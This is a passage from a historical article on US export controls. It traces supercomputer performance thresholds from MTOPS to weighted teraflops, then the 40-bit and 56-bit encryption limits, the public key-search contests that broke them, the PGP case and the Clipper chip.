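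The limit could also have followed the Top 500, a list of the world's most powerful computers that two universities update twice a year. Any machine fast enough to make the list, or its top 250 or 100, would have needed a licence. The ranking uses a public benchmark, and one or two new chips would not have shifted it much. GAO recorded no objection from its experts, but the limit would have risen with the market, like the index industry proposed in 1990.

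The 1998 Stanford study had discussed rating each machine by its largest possible configuration, because owners could add processors after delivery. Critics replied that buyers could still link several machines together or fit faster chips that did not exist at the time of sale. Analysts at Livermore favoured a limit set at the level of clusters, which was then 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS. Critics asked how officials would choose the figure consistently, but President Clinton's January 2001 limit of 85,000 MTOPS came close to the Livermore proposal.

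Remote monitoring would have replaced the guard in the computer room with a device that reported to the United States. Monitoring would have required the buyer's cooperation, and laboratory officials warned that a buyer left alone with the device could tamper with it. Even a working monitor could not have shown what problem the computer was solving. Controls on software or networking equipment were difficult because anyone could download Linux and factories in many countries made the switches and cards.

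One Defense Department official wanted to measure how quickly a processor could exchange data with its main memory. This would have singled out traditional supercomputers, which used specialised processors and sold about 300 units a year. The department was still studying the idea in 2000. The later rating did not measure memory speed, but it was also meant to separate these machines from computers built with ordinary chips.

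### Two steps to 190,000 MTOPS

The Bush administration began its own review in late 2001. The Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) described the goal as setting the limit just above the computing power that risky buyers could obtain from non-American sources, including by clustering. Few sales still needed an individual licence. In fiscal 2001 the department approved 32 licences for high-performance computers, worth $96.9 million, and refused one.

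On 2 January 2002 the administration raised the Tier 3 licence limit from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, effective 5 March. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the reported reason was Intel's new Itanium, a single chip rated at 6,500 MTOPS. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least three times the level at which Congress had required notices in 1998.

The Wassenaar members moved more slowly, keeping their own limit at 28,000 MTOPS until December 2002, when they too agreed on 190,000. The United States put that agreement into its rules on 10 December 2003, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) explains. The same number therefore entered American rules twice, with different effects. From March 2002 a seller could ship a 100,000-MTOPS computer to a civilian buyer in China under a licence exception, if the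 sale met its conditions. After December 2003 the seller needed neither a licence nor the exception.

Clinton had urged his successor to seek repeal of the 1998 computer provisions, but in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep them, so the reports to Congress and the inspections of exported machines continued. In January 2002 a department official, Michael Garcia, had testified that about 700 inspections were backlogged. Some were for computers that had since fallen below the limit. He said the Chinese authorities had refused access to more advanced ones.

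### Adjusted peak performance

In 2004 the Commerce Department convened an expert panel, a step it had rejected four years earlier. The panel agreed to replace MTOPS, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). Wassenaar members adopted the new rating, adjusted peak performance (APP), in December 2005, and US rules followed on 24 April 2006.

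When it explained the change, the Bureau of Industry and Security named two main faults in the old formula. The formula underrated vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and which the government considered especially valuable for military work. It also counted operations on short numbers, many of which had been added to cheap chips to handle sound and pictures. Counting them could make a computer look up to twice as fast at scientific work as it was.

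APP counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. For each processor, the exporter multiplies the number of these operations in a clock cycle by the number of cycles in a second. This gives the rate, R. The exporter then multiplies R by a weight, W, and adds up the results for all the processors:

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

The weighting factor W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), or one trillion weighted operations a second. The first limit was 0.75 WT.

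A hypothetical server chip runs at 3 gigahertz and completes one 64-bit addition and one 64-bit multiplication in each cycle. Its peak speed, R, is 2 × 3 billion operations a second, or 0.006 trillion. The chip is not a vector processor, so it rates 0.3 × 0.006, or 0.0018 WT. A computer could contain 416 of these chips and stay below the 0.75 WT limit. A vector processor with the same peak speed would rate 0.0054 WT, and the limit would allow only 138 of them.

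Under the old formula, each of these chips counts as two elements of 3,000 MTOPS. A shared-memory computer with 42 of them rates 3,000 + (83 × 0.75 × 3,000), or 189,750 MTOPS, which is just below the old limit. The change of metric therefore also relaxed the limit tenfold for this chip. The bureau acknowledged that it was loosening the control, by an amount that depended on the machine's design. Any computer below 190,000 MTOPS was also below 0.75 WT.

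The new rating was simpler, and it stopped multimedia instructions from inflating the result, but it did much less to close the gap between theoretical and actual speed. The weights were averages based on benchmarks and a range of programs, and the bureau called the 0.3 weight a "rough approximation". Two non-vector computers with the same peak still received the same rating, even if one had much faster memory. The bureau had considered formulas that included memory speed or the links between processors, but found these raised problems of definition or required manufacturers to reveal more trade secrets.

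Like CTP, APP ignored computers joined by a local network or through software. By 2006 this was in effect a concession, because the government set the limit partly by looking at Chinese clusters of ordinary computers in the Top 500 and no longer tried to prevent such clusters. Unlike CTP, APP also gives a rating of zero to any processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, however fast it handles shorter numbers. The rules on AI chips since 2022 use a different rating that counts operations on shorter numbers.

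### How officials chose 0.75

GAO reviewed the decision in 2006 and could not determine why the agencies had picked 0.75 WT over other levels they had considered. It also criticized them for relying on the Top 500 list, whose data came from the computers' owners and makers. The Commerce Department replied that entrants had to submit Linpack results and accept random checks, and that the list's figures matched Defense Department tests on comparable machines. Neither Commerce nor Defense told GAO how many machines the comparison covered.

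The missing reasoning was a more serious problem than the errors in the Top 500. A few errors would not have changed the fact that China could build powerful clusters, but this did not show that 0.75 was the right number. The president's report also did not cover all military uses, although the law required it to. The Defense Department said a full list was impractical because there were so many uses and computers changed so fast. It added that computers lasted only three to six years, so many exported machines were becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a machine too old for the US government might still help a country of concern.

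The dispute affected few sales. Since 2002 the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers on strict conditions, and the new limit freed all but one of them from those conditions. The bureau expected six fewer applications over the next six months, a drop of about 90 per cent.

### The limit today

The limit continued to rise. Wassenaar agreed on an increase in December 2009, and the president reported to Congress in February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception APP (Section 740.7 of the EAR)* dates the amended American levels to 24 June 2011. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) records another increase after the December 2015 Wassenaar meeting. By 2022 the limit was 29 WT.

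The limit rose to 70 WT on 14 March 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that commercial servers with room for 32 processor chips were approaching the old limit, and that banks, hospitals and other businesses wanted faster database machines. The argument resembled the one for eight-processor Pentium servers in 1999, but officials now left room for a few years' growth instead of six months'. A computer without vector processors reaches 70 WT at a theoretical peak of about 233 trillion 64-bit operations a second.

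Above that level, a sale to a Tier 3 country needs an individual licence. In December 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's licence exception for computers covered every computer for Tier 1 countries and none for Tier 3, which still had 50 members, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Slower machines usually need no licence under this limit, but the rules on AI chips, weapons-related uses and particular buyers can still require one.

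The US abandoned the Tier 2 limits, the separate limit on military buyers and the use of MTOPS to rate whole computers. It kept a Tier 3 threshold and the duty to report increases to Congress, and the Commerce Department last reported one in January 2023. The strictest threshold hardly changed. In 2006 the bureau converted the 6 MTOPS limit for countries such as Iran and Syria to 0.00001 WT, roughly the rating of an Intel 386, a chip from the 1980s. A government that wants to refuse nearly every sale to a country has little reason to raise its limit when home computers get faster.

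### All the limits since 1991

The dates for 1999 to 2002 are announcement dates. McLoughlin and Fergusson date the first row to 1992, when the Commerce Department adopted the definition agreed with Japan in 1991.

| Date | Limit | Legal effect above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | The machine is a supercomputer; safeguards depend on the country |
| September 1993 | 194 MTOPS | Individual licence (previously from 12.5) |
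| February 1994 | 260 MTOPS | Individual licence for most destinations; 500 or 1,000 for approved countries |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The machine is a supercomputer |
| 1994 to 2006 | 6 MTOPS, then 0.00001 WT | Licence for Iran, Syria and some other countries |
| January 1996 | 10,000 MTOPS | Tier 2 licence; 20,000 in 1999, 33,000 and 45,000 in 2000, ended in 2001 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Tier 3 licence |
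| February 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS | Notice before a Tier 3 sale; 6,500 and 12,500 in 2000, 28,000 and 85,000 in 2001 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Tier 3 licence |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | Tier 3 licence |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 licence, all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 licence |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 licence |
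| December 2003 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 licence; most sales at or below it no longer need even a licence exception |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | Tier 3 licence |
| 2011 to 2022 | Increases to 29 WT | Tier 3 licence |
| March 2023 | 70 WT | Tier 3 licence |

The 1991 and 2002 thresholds triggered different requirements. In 1991, special safeguards began at 195 MTOPS, and many slower computers already needed licences. In 2002, licensing for Tier 3 began at 190,000 MTOPS. The rise between the two figures, about 970 times or one doubling every 13 months, therefore doesn't measure how fast the licensing threshold rose.

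The Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers gives a fairer comparison. It rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS between 1996 and 2002, doubling about every 15 months on average. It stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then doubled roughly every six months. From 2006 to 2023, the limit rose from 0.75 WT to 70 WT, doubling about every two years and seven months.

The MTOPS and WT rows can't be compared directly, because there is no fixed conversion between the two units. The bureau converted many of its minor limits in 2006 by finding a chip whose MTOPS rating matched the old limit and calculating that chip's APP. A limit of 12,000 MTOPS in one part of the rules became 0.003 WT, while a limit of 28,000 MTOPS in another became 0.002 WT.

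## The 40-bit and 56-bit limits and how they were broken

Unlike computers, encryption started out on the State Department's munitions list. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) traces this to the years after the Second World War, when cryptography was almost entirely military. A few companies made cipher machines, and governments were their best customers. The State Department therefore treated all encryption as a munition, whatever its strength or purpose. It took advice on exports from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts and decodes foreign communications.

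To export a munition, a company needed an individual licence that named the product and the final customer. Approval could take weeks or months, often longer than a customer allowed for buying an entire computer system. Software makers who sold through dealers might not know who the final customer was. The law on munitions also did not take into account whether similar products were available from foreign suppliers.

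Once banks and other businesses needed encryption too, officials tried to separate civilian from military products by strength, which Diffie and Landau compare to sorting guns by calibre. Hunters use rifles and only armies use artillery, so calibre is some guide to a gun's purpose. The strength of encryption isn't a similar guide, because a system that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message. A limit on key length could keep some messages readable to an eavesdropper, but it couldn't distinguish civilian from military use.

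### The Data Encryption Standard

The best-known commercial cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), was a government standard. The National Bureau of Standards, part of the Commerce Department, proposed it in 1975, based on a design by IBM. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), IBM's original version had a 128-bit key and the standard had a 56-bit one. NSA had recommended changes to the design, and people suspected the agency of weakening it. The shorter key did weaken it, but some of NSA's other changes seem to have made DES stronger against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that few people knew about at the time.

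DES became a federal standard in 1977. Government agencies had to use it for sensitive but unclassified information, and many companies also adopted it. Critics already thought the key was too short. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* cites a 1977 paper in which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman designed a $20 million machine that would find one DES key a day. The government reviewed the standard every five years and renewed it as late as 1993.

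### The 1992 understanding

By the early 1990s software companies wanted to build encryption into ordinary programs and sell them abroad. Mel Levine, a California congressman, introduced a bill to remove export limits on any commercially available encryption program, and NSA agreed to a compromise. Reason's *Code Words* (1992) dates the agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade body, to 17 July 1992. The government would give fast approval to mass-market programs that used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a key of no more than 40 bits. Industry representatives could meet NSA twice a year to ask for more. That September, Garfinkel's *NSA allows encryption* reported that DES remained barred from exported mass-market software.

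Both approved ciphers were trade secrets of one California company, RSA Data Security, so outside experts couldn't examine them, which made critics suspicious. In *Re: PEM and the NSA/SPA draft agreement*, a message to a mailing list on secure email, John (1992) complained that an earlier draft had also required programs to openly transmit their initializing vector, a starting value that helps scramble a message. He wondered whether keeping it secret would defeat NSA's decryption machines. Eugene Spafford, a security specialist at Purdue University, suggested to Garfinkel that NSA might know how to break the two ciphers. Neither man offered evidence of a hidden flaw, and NSA didn't need one if it could try every 40-bit key.

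Estimates of how long that would take varied widely. Garfinkel's article gives one year for a computer running 100 million instructions a second. Avadis Tevanian, who directed system software at the computer maker NeXT, said a few hundred of his company's workstations could do it in a day. Diffie and Landau later wrote that a personal computer of 1992 could do it in a month or so. That seems much too fast. Three years after the agreement, a Pentium computer tried 10,200 RC4 keys a second in tests reported by Adam Back (1995) in *Another SSL breakage*. At that speed, it would have needed about 20 months on average.

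### Two browsers and two kinds of key

Netscape's web browser brought 40-bit encryption to a mass audience. The company made a version for sale in the United States that could use RC4 with a 128-bit key, and an export version that used a 40-bit key. Metzger (1995), in *Re: SSL message broken*, pointed out that the copy anyone could download from the internet had always used 40 bits. Americans who hadn't bought the stronger version therefore had 40-bit encryption too.

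Microsoft's *Cryptography Export Restrictions* warned customers that two groups of users could communicate only at the longest key length that both their programs supported. An American company with 128-bit software therefore had to drop to 40 bits to exchange encrypted mail with a foreign office that used the export version.

Diffie and Landau argue that the export controls came to matter at least as much at home as abroad. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales in other countries. Developing two versions of a product was expensive, and a stronger domestic version showed foreign customers that theirs was inferior, so many companies had good reason to sell the weak version everywhere.

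The 40-bit limit applied to the symmetric key, which both sides use to scramble and unscramble the traffic. A browser and a website that have never been in contact use public-key cryptography to agree on this key safely. The website publishes a public key that anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps the matching private key, the only key that can decrypt them. The browser generates a symmetric key, encrypts it with the public key and sends it to the website.

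Public keys had a separate export limit, usually 512 bits. Learn Export Compliance's *Guide to New US Encryption Export Regulations* lists the same limit in later rules, alongside a 64-bit limit for symmetric keys. The public-key limit is so much higher because an attacker doesn't have to try every possible private key. In the RSA system, the attacker can instead calculate the private key by finding the two prime numbers whose product is part of the public key, which takes far less work. Clayton records that a team factored a 512-bit number in a little over seven months, using 292 computers and, for the last stage, a Cray. A determined group could therefore break a 512-bit public key but not a 128-bit symmetric key.

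### The arithmetic of trying every key

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits and therefore 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many values. If a machine tests r keys a second, a complete search for an n-bit key takes

T = 2ⁿ / r

seconds. The attacker finds the key halfway through on average. The table uses a speed of 90 billion keys a second, about that of a machine built in 1998 to search for DES keys.

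| Key length | Possible keys | Complete search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 52 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 6.5 years |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 440 million years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 120 billion billion years |

Dividing the keys among many machines doesn't help much against 128-bit keys, since a billion such machines would still need 120 billion years. The cipher also affects the speed of the search. RC4 takes longer than DES to set up for each new key, so the same money buys a slower search.

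In the January 1996 report *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, Blaze, Diffie and five colleagues assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubles every 18 months. An attacker spending the same amount can then search twice as many keys after 18 months, so a key of fixed length loses one bit of strength in that time. At that rate, the 16-bit difference between the 40-bit limit and 56-bit DES equals 24 years of hardware progress.

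A programmer can add the extra key bits in an afternoon. According to Blaze and colleagues, encrypting with a 128-bit key usually takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. If attackers' computing power doubles every 18 months, the 72 bits that a 128-bit key adds to DES's 56 would offset 108 years of that growth.

Under the same rule, a fixed limit on key length grew stricter every year, because users needed two more bits every three years to keep the same protection. *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* assumes that DES was secure enough for commerce until 1982. On that assumption, a business needed about 63 bits by 1992, when the agreement with NSA allowed 40.

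Blaze and colleagues estimated what different attackers could do in late 1995. The cheapest had only idle computers. A better equipped one could buy programmable chips, which a user can configure for a particular task, and a rich one could design custom chips. These are their average search times, with the fastest equipment they considered for each budget:

| Budget | Equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
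|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | Idle computers | 1 week | Infeasible |
| $400 | One programmable chip | 5 hours | 38 years |
| $10,000 | Programmable chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes |
| $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

"Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security" concluded that a user who feared an intelligence agency needed a key of at least 75 bits. It recommended 90 bits for new systems because data might have to stay secret for 20 years, and faster hardware would reduce a key's effective strength by about 14 bits in that time. It also warned that these were minimum lengths for a cipher with no flaws.

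The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, had supported the one-day meeting that led to the report, and its members had an obvious interest in the conclusions. But anyone could check the arithmetic. Clayton thought the speeds given for programmable chips were too optimistic, but said this changed the necessary key length by only a couple of bits. Because each additional bit doubles the work, even a large error in the estimated cost of an attack has little effect on the recommended key length.

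### Breaking the 40-bit limit

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a member of the Cypherpunks internet mailing list, posted the record of an encrypted order sent from a Netscape browser to the company's own server, and challenged readers to decode it. Damien Doligez, a computer scientist in France, did so in August. Doligez (1995) explained in *SSL message broken* that he had written a "quick-and-dirty" program and run it on almost every machine he had access to, about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three research institutions. The machines tested an average of 850,000 keys a second and found the right one in eight days, after trying just over half the possible keys.

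David Byers and Eric Young, working with Back, also solved the challenge at almost the same time. They had divided the keys between them to test their software before a larger group effort. Most of their speed came from a MasPar parallel computer with 16,000 processors, which tested 1.5 million keys a second. Back calculated that this machine alone could have tried every key in eight and a half days.

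Neither search needed a budget. Doligez thanked the institutions for their computer time and noted that most of the staff were on holiday. Netscape replied that he had decoded only one message, and that this took 64 MIPS-years of computing, the work of a computer running a million instructions a second for 64 years. The company considered this too much trouble for a thief who wanted a credit card number. That would be true of a thief who had to pay for the computing, but Doligez had shown that some people could get it for free. Netscape also asked its customers to help lobby against the export controls.

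The searches soon got faster. For Finney's second challenge that August, about 200 volunteers shared the work over the internet and finished in 32 hours. In December, a Netscape employee confirmed that a Massachusetts company claimed to have solved the original challenge with a single $83,000 computer (Weinstein, 1995, *Re: Netscape 40-bit cracking*).

RSA Data Security began offering prizes for such searches in January 1997. Trei (2001) says in *RC5-64 attack reaches 50% mark* that he proposed the contests, mainly to prove that 56-bit DES was inadequate. RSA sold encryption products and stood to gain from looser rules, but its motives don't affect the results.

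Goldberg, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, won the 40-bit prize on the first day. In *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, Goldberg (1997) announced that he had found the key in just under three and a half hours with about 250 idle workstations at the university, which together tested 100 billion keys an hour. The decrypted message was "This is why you should use a longer key." He had some luck in finding the key after testing only about a third of the possibilities, since a complete search at that speed would have taken 11 hours.

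A 48-bit key was broken in February. Neumann (1997), in *48-bit RC5 bites the dust*, reports that Germano Caronni, a graduate student in Zurich, and his helpers needed 312 hours and 3,500 computers. The extra eight bits multiplied the number of possible keys by 256, but the search took only about 90 times as long as Goldberg's because Caronni used many more computers.

### Breaking DES

The DES contest began on the same day as the 40-bit one. Rocke Verser of Colorado started DESCHALL, a volunteer project that divided the keys among computers across the internet. In June, Verser announced the decoded message in *WE FOUND IT!* (1997): "Strong cryptography makes the world a safer place." By Clayton's figures, up to 14,000 computers had taken part on a single day, and the project had tested 52 per cent of the keys. Breaking the message took 96 days, according to a press release from the Electronic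 Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group (EFF, 1999). A rival Swedish group could distribute its software around the world, and DESCHALL credited it with testing nearly 10 quadrillion keys, about 14 per cent of the total.

Critics of the export controls cited this result as proof that DES was breakable, while government officials cited it as evidence that breaking DES was impractical. In March 1998 Robert Litt of the Justice Department told a Senate subcommittee that decoding one message had taken 14,000 Pentium-class computers four months, and that "obviously these kinds of resources are not available to the FBI".

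At a House hearing the previous June, the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, had asked NSA's deputy director, William Crowell, how long a $3 million Cray would need to decode a message. Crowell answered "64 bits, 7,000 years". This may have been a fair estimate for a Cray, but Blaze and colleagues had explained that general-purpose computers like the Cray are an expensive way to search for keys, because so much of their equipment does nothing to test them. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) had already provided a detailed design for a $1 million machine with custom chips that would find a DES key in three and a half hours on average.

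The Electronic Frontier Foundation decided to build such a machine because published designs had changed few minds. EFF's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) About the Electronic Frontier Foundation's "DES Cracker" Machine* (1998) puts the budget at about $210,000, with $80,000 for design and testing and $130,000 for materials. Volunteers wrote the control software in four or five weeks. The project took about 18 months and had a core team of fewer than ten people, none of them full-time.

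The machine was an ordinary personal computer attached to 27 boards of custom chips. Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed* explains that each chip had 24 search units, which worked through separate ranges of keys. A unit decoded a small piece of the message with each key and kept the key only if the result could be part of a real message, for example because it contained only ordinary text characters. The personal computer then checked the few keys that remained. The machine could therefore find a key even when its operators knew very little about the message's contents.

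The machine started on RSA's next DES contest at 9 a.m. on Monday, 13 July 1998, and found the key 56 hours later, on Wednesday afternoon, after testing just under a quarter of the possible keys. By then about 37,000 search units were working, each testing 2.5 million keys a second. The average speed was 88.8 billion keys a second. A machine that tested 64-bit keys at this speed would find the right one in at most six and a half years, compared with Crowell's figure of 7,000 years, and would cost less than a tenth as much as the Cray.

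The real machine was also much slower than Blaze and colleagues had predicted. They thought $300,000 worth of custom chips would find a DES key in three hours, while the foundation designed its machine to take four and a half days on average. The foundation's part-time team built only one machine, so it paid far more per chip than a large buyer would have. Even so, the report had overestimated what a small organisation could do for the same money by a factor of about 25. That error is equivalent to less than five bits of key length, too little to have made DES secure.

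In January 1999 the foundation's machine joined nearly 100,000 personal computers that volunteers had connected through a group called Distributed.Net. Together they won RSA's last DES contest in 22 hours and 15 minutes, and were testing 245 billion keys a second when they found the right one.

The published times depend partly on luck, because a search can find the right key early or late. The last column of this table therefore gives the time each search would have taken to try every possible key at its average speed. The machine counts and speeds come from the announcements and from Clayton's survey.

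| Search | Machines and cost | Time taken | Keys covered | Time for all keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995, 40-bit RC4 | 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, borrowed | 8 days | 53% | 15 days |
| August 1995, 40-bit RC4 | About 200 volunteers | 32 hours | 47% | 68 hours |
| January 1997, 40-bit RC5 | 250 idle workstations | 3.5 hours | 32% | 11 hours |
| February 1997, 48-bit RC5 | 3,500 or more volunteer computers | 13 days | 58% | 23 days |
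| June 1997, DES | Up to 14,000 volunteer computers a day | About 90 days | 52% | 174 days |
| February 1998, DES | Distributed.Net volunteers | 39 days | 88% | 44 days |
| July 1998, DES | One custom machine, about $210,000 | 56 hours | 25% | 9 days |
| January 1999, DES | The custom machine and nearly 100,000 computers | 22 hours | 22% | 4 days |

The time for a complete DES search fell by a factor of about 40 in the 19 months from June 1997. Cheaper hardware would account for a factor of about two under the 18-month rule. The rest came from custom chips and from the internet, which let thousands of people lend computers they already owned. Neither idea was new, but anyone who based a key-length limit on the speed of a single computer would have missed both.

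Longer keys were much harder to break. *Project RC5*, Distributed.Net's page on its other contests, says that volunteers found a 64-bit key in July 2002, after 1,757 days. Nobody came close to searching through all possible 128-bit keys.

### What the agencies needed

Doligez had written that exportable encryption was supposed to be weak enough for governments to break and strong enough to resist amateurs. The 40-bit searches proved that amateurs could break it too. The DES machine proved that 56 bits no longer protected anyone whose enemy could spend a few hundred thousand dollars, a group that included most large companies. The results were strong because the organisers published the challenges in advance and anyone could check the answers.

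The announcements showed that the policy harmed users, but they couldn't show that the 40-bit limit had stopped helping NSA eavesdrop. If students could break 40-bit messages, the agency could too, and from its point of view that was the purpose of the limit.

The agency also had to pick out which messages to attack, whereas contestants are given theirs. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select a message for recording, and that encryption interferes with this selection even if the key is short. When only a few people encrypt, their messages stand out and the agency can record them all, but if encryption were common, the recordings would soon fill its disks. They thought that 40-bit encryption on even a few per cent of the world's traffic would have been a formidable barrier in 1992.

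The 1996 report estimated that a $300 million machine would find a 40-bit key in 0.0002 seconds. At that rate it could open 5,000 messages a second and might help to sort traffic as it arrived. With 56-bit DES, the same machine would need 12 seconds for each message and could open 7,200 a day. That would be enough to read the mail of chosen targets, but not to search everyone's mail for new ones. An agency could therefore have good reason to resist the export of DES long after it was able to break the cipher.

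We don't know how well these figures describe NSA. Freeh and Crowell testified that the government could not break strong encryption by trying every key. Clayton notes that experts expected major governments to have had DES-cracking machines for years, though no government had admitted having one. The foundation's machine showed that NSA could easily have afforded one. This makes the testimony hard to accept for DES, but it doesn't prove that the agency had built such a machine.

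Litt argued that searching for keys took too long for the police to protect public safety. A machine that needs four and a half days to read one message is too slow in a kidnapping case. For this reason the FBI had little use for a 56-bit limit, and the administration was promoting key recovery, in which a third party can supply the key to the authorities.

Diffie and Landau wrote that a 40-bit limit could hardly have pleased either side in 1992. Raising it to 56 bits would have protected users from students with borrowed workstations, but NSA would have lost most of its ability to read traffic in bulk. Companies would still have been exposed to foreign intelligence services, which could build the same machines as NSA.

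## How the encryption limits were given up, 1993–2000

The 40-bit limit constrained software companies much more than individuals, because companies could lose sales if they ignored it. In June 1991 someone posted a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to Usenet, a worldwide collection of internet discussion groups. PGP used 128-bit keys, and within a few years people around the world could get it.

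Philip Zimmermann, an American software engineer, wrote the program. His lawyer, Dubois, wrote in *Dubois' correspondence* that Zimmermann had released it in response to a Senate bill containing "very disturbing anti-privacy language". Attempts to keep the program inside the United States failed, as did a later attempt by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a newer version. The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped* quotes Dubois as saying that his client "gave it to friends" and wanted people to pass it around, but never intentionally exported it.

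The government investigated Zimmermann for three years. The maximum penalty for exporting such a program without a licence was 51 months in prison, according to Arthur in the Independent. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that prosecutors dropped the investigation on 11 January 1996 and declined to charge anyone else over the Usenet posting. They gave no reason. One of them warned in the Wall Street Journal against concluding that the internet was "now free for export". Dubois had pointed out that the government would have to prove that Zimmermann himself exported PGP or conspired to. He had also noted that no law settled the point, and it was still unsettled when the case ended.

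The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explained why encryption software was harder to control than hardware. Officials could control encryption hardware about as well as other munitions. But a floppy disk holding an encryption program looks like any other, and one copy taken abroad can be duplicated perfectly any number of times. The countries that American intelligence most wanted to listen to were also among the least likely to respect software copyright.

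### The same program on paper and on disk

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and computers translate into instructions they can run. In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department about a cryptography textbook that printed the source code of several strong ciphers. The department let him export the book but not a diskette with the same code.

The department reasoned that code on a disk would make it easier for foreign intelligence services to encrypt their messages. This was partly right, since the owner of a book has to type or scan the code before using it, but that was a small obstacle for anyone with a motive. In 1998 Network Associates, which had bought Zimmermann's company, arranged for a Swiss firm to develop its own version of PGP from a book that Zimmermann had published. A Dutch firm sold the result under the PGP name. According to the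 Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, Network Associates believed this was legal because it could export the book and gave the Swiss firm no technical help.

### Counting foreign products

Opponents of the limits argued that foreign customers could already buy strong encryption outside the United States. Their main evidence was an ongoing survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company. In March 1996 the survey listed 1,181 encryption products worldwide. By 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries and 963 American ones. A George Washington University study of June 1999 found more than 800 foreign products from 35 countries.

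These figures are counts of products, not users, and are weak evidence of quality. When the National Research Council's committee examined the survey, Trusted Information Systems had brochures for the 800 or so products it had found but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products. The 1999 study identified strong encryption in at least 167 foreign products, about a fifth of its total.

The committee read some of the brochures and manuals and found serious mistakes. One British program used 56-bit DES but let the user choose a key one character long. Its manual recommended at least six characters, using only letters and digits, and the program ignored capitalization. That gives 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible six-character keys. 40-bit encryption allows about 500 times as many, so a customer who followed the manual could get less protection than the American export limit allowed. The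 committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average.

In January 1996 the Commerce Department and NSA reported finding no foreign general-purpose software with built-in encryption. This is consistent with the survey, which covered mostly separate security products. The difference mattered because people use encryption much more often when it comes inside a program they already have.

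### The case for weak defaults

Many users keep a product's default settings, the ones it has when it leaves the manufacturer, even though they can usually change them. The strongest argument for the export limits depended more on this habit than on stopping determined people from getting PGP.

According to the National Research Council, the main purposes of the controls were to delay the spread of strong encryption and to give the government an early look at new products and some influence over their design. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would eventually lose some of their ability to read foreign communications. Meanwhile, much of the traffic they intercepted was not encrypted. American companies accounted for more than half of world sales of information technology, so weak encryption settings in their products could keep much of the world's traffic readable.

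Microsoft, for example, shipped Windows NT 4.0 everywhere, including the United States, with a 40-bit encryption module. Americans could legally replace the module with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not bother.

Police had a similar argument. Supporters of the controls conceded that a drug cartel could write its own encryption software, but thought it would still have to deal with banks and airlines. If those companies used products that gave the authorities access, investigators would see at least part of the cartel's business. Supporters also pointed out that criminals still used telephones after decades of wiretapping, because telephones were convenient.

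This argument for the limits was better than the product counts made it seem, because a strong program that few people use barely hinders eavesdropping. But it supported the limits only as a way to delay the spread of strong encryption, not to prevent it. The committee noted that major powers tended to make their own encryption, which American export rules couldn't restrict. It also doubted that the rules alone explained the unencrypted traffic, since Americans could use any encryption they liked and rarely did.

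### The Clipper chip

Key recovery, at first called key escrow, seemed to offer a way out of this conflict. Users would get strong encryption, and a third party would keep a spare key for the authorities. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed building key escrow into telephones with a chip called Clipper, which companies would be allowed to export.

Every Clipper chip had its own permanent key. The government split this key in two and gave one part to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to the Treasury. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's permanent key. Investigators with legal authority could collect both parts, recover the call's key from the block and decrypt the conversation.

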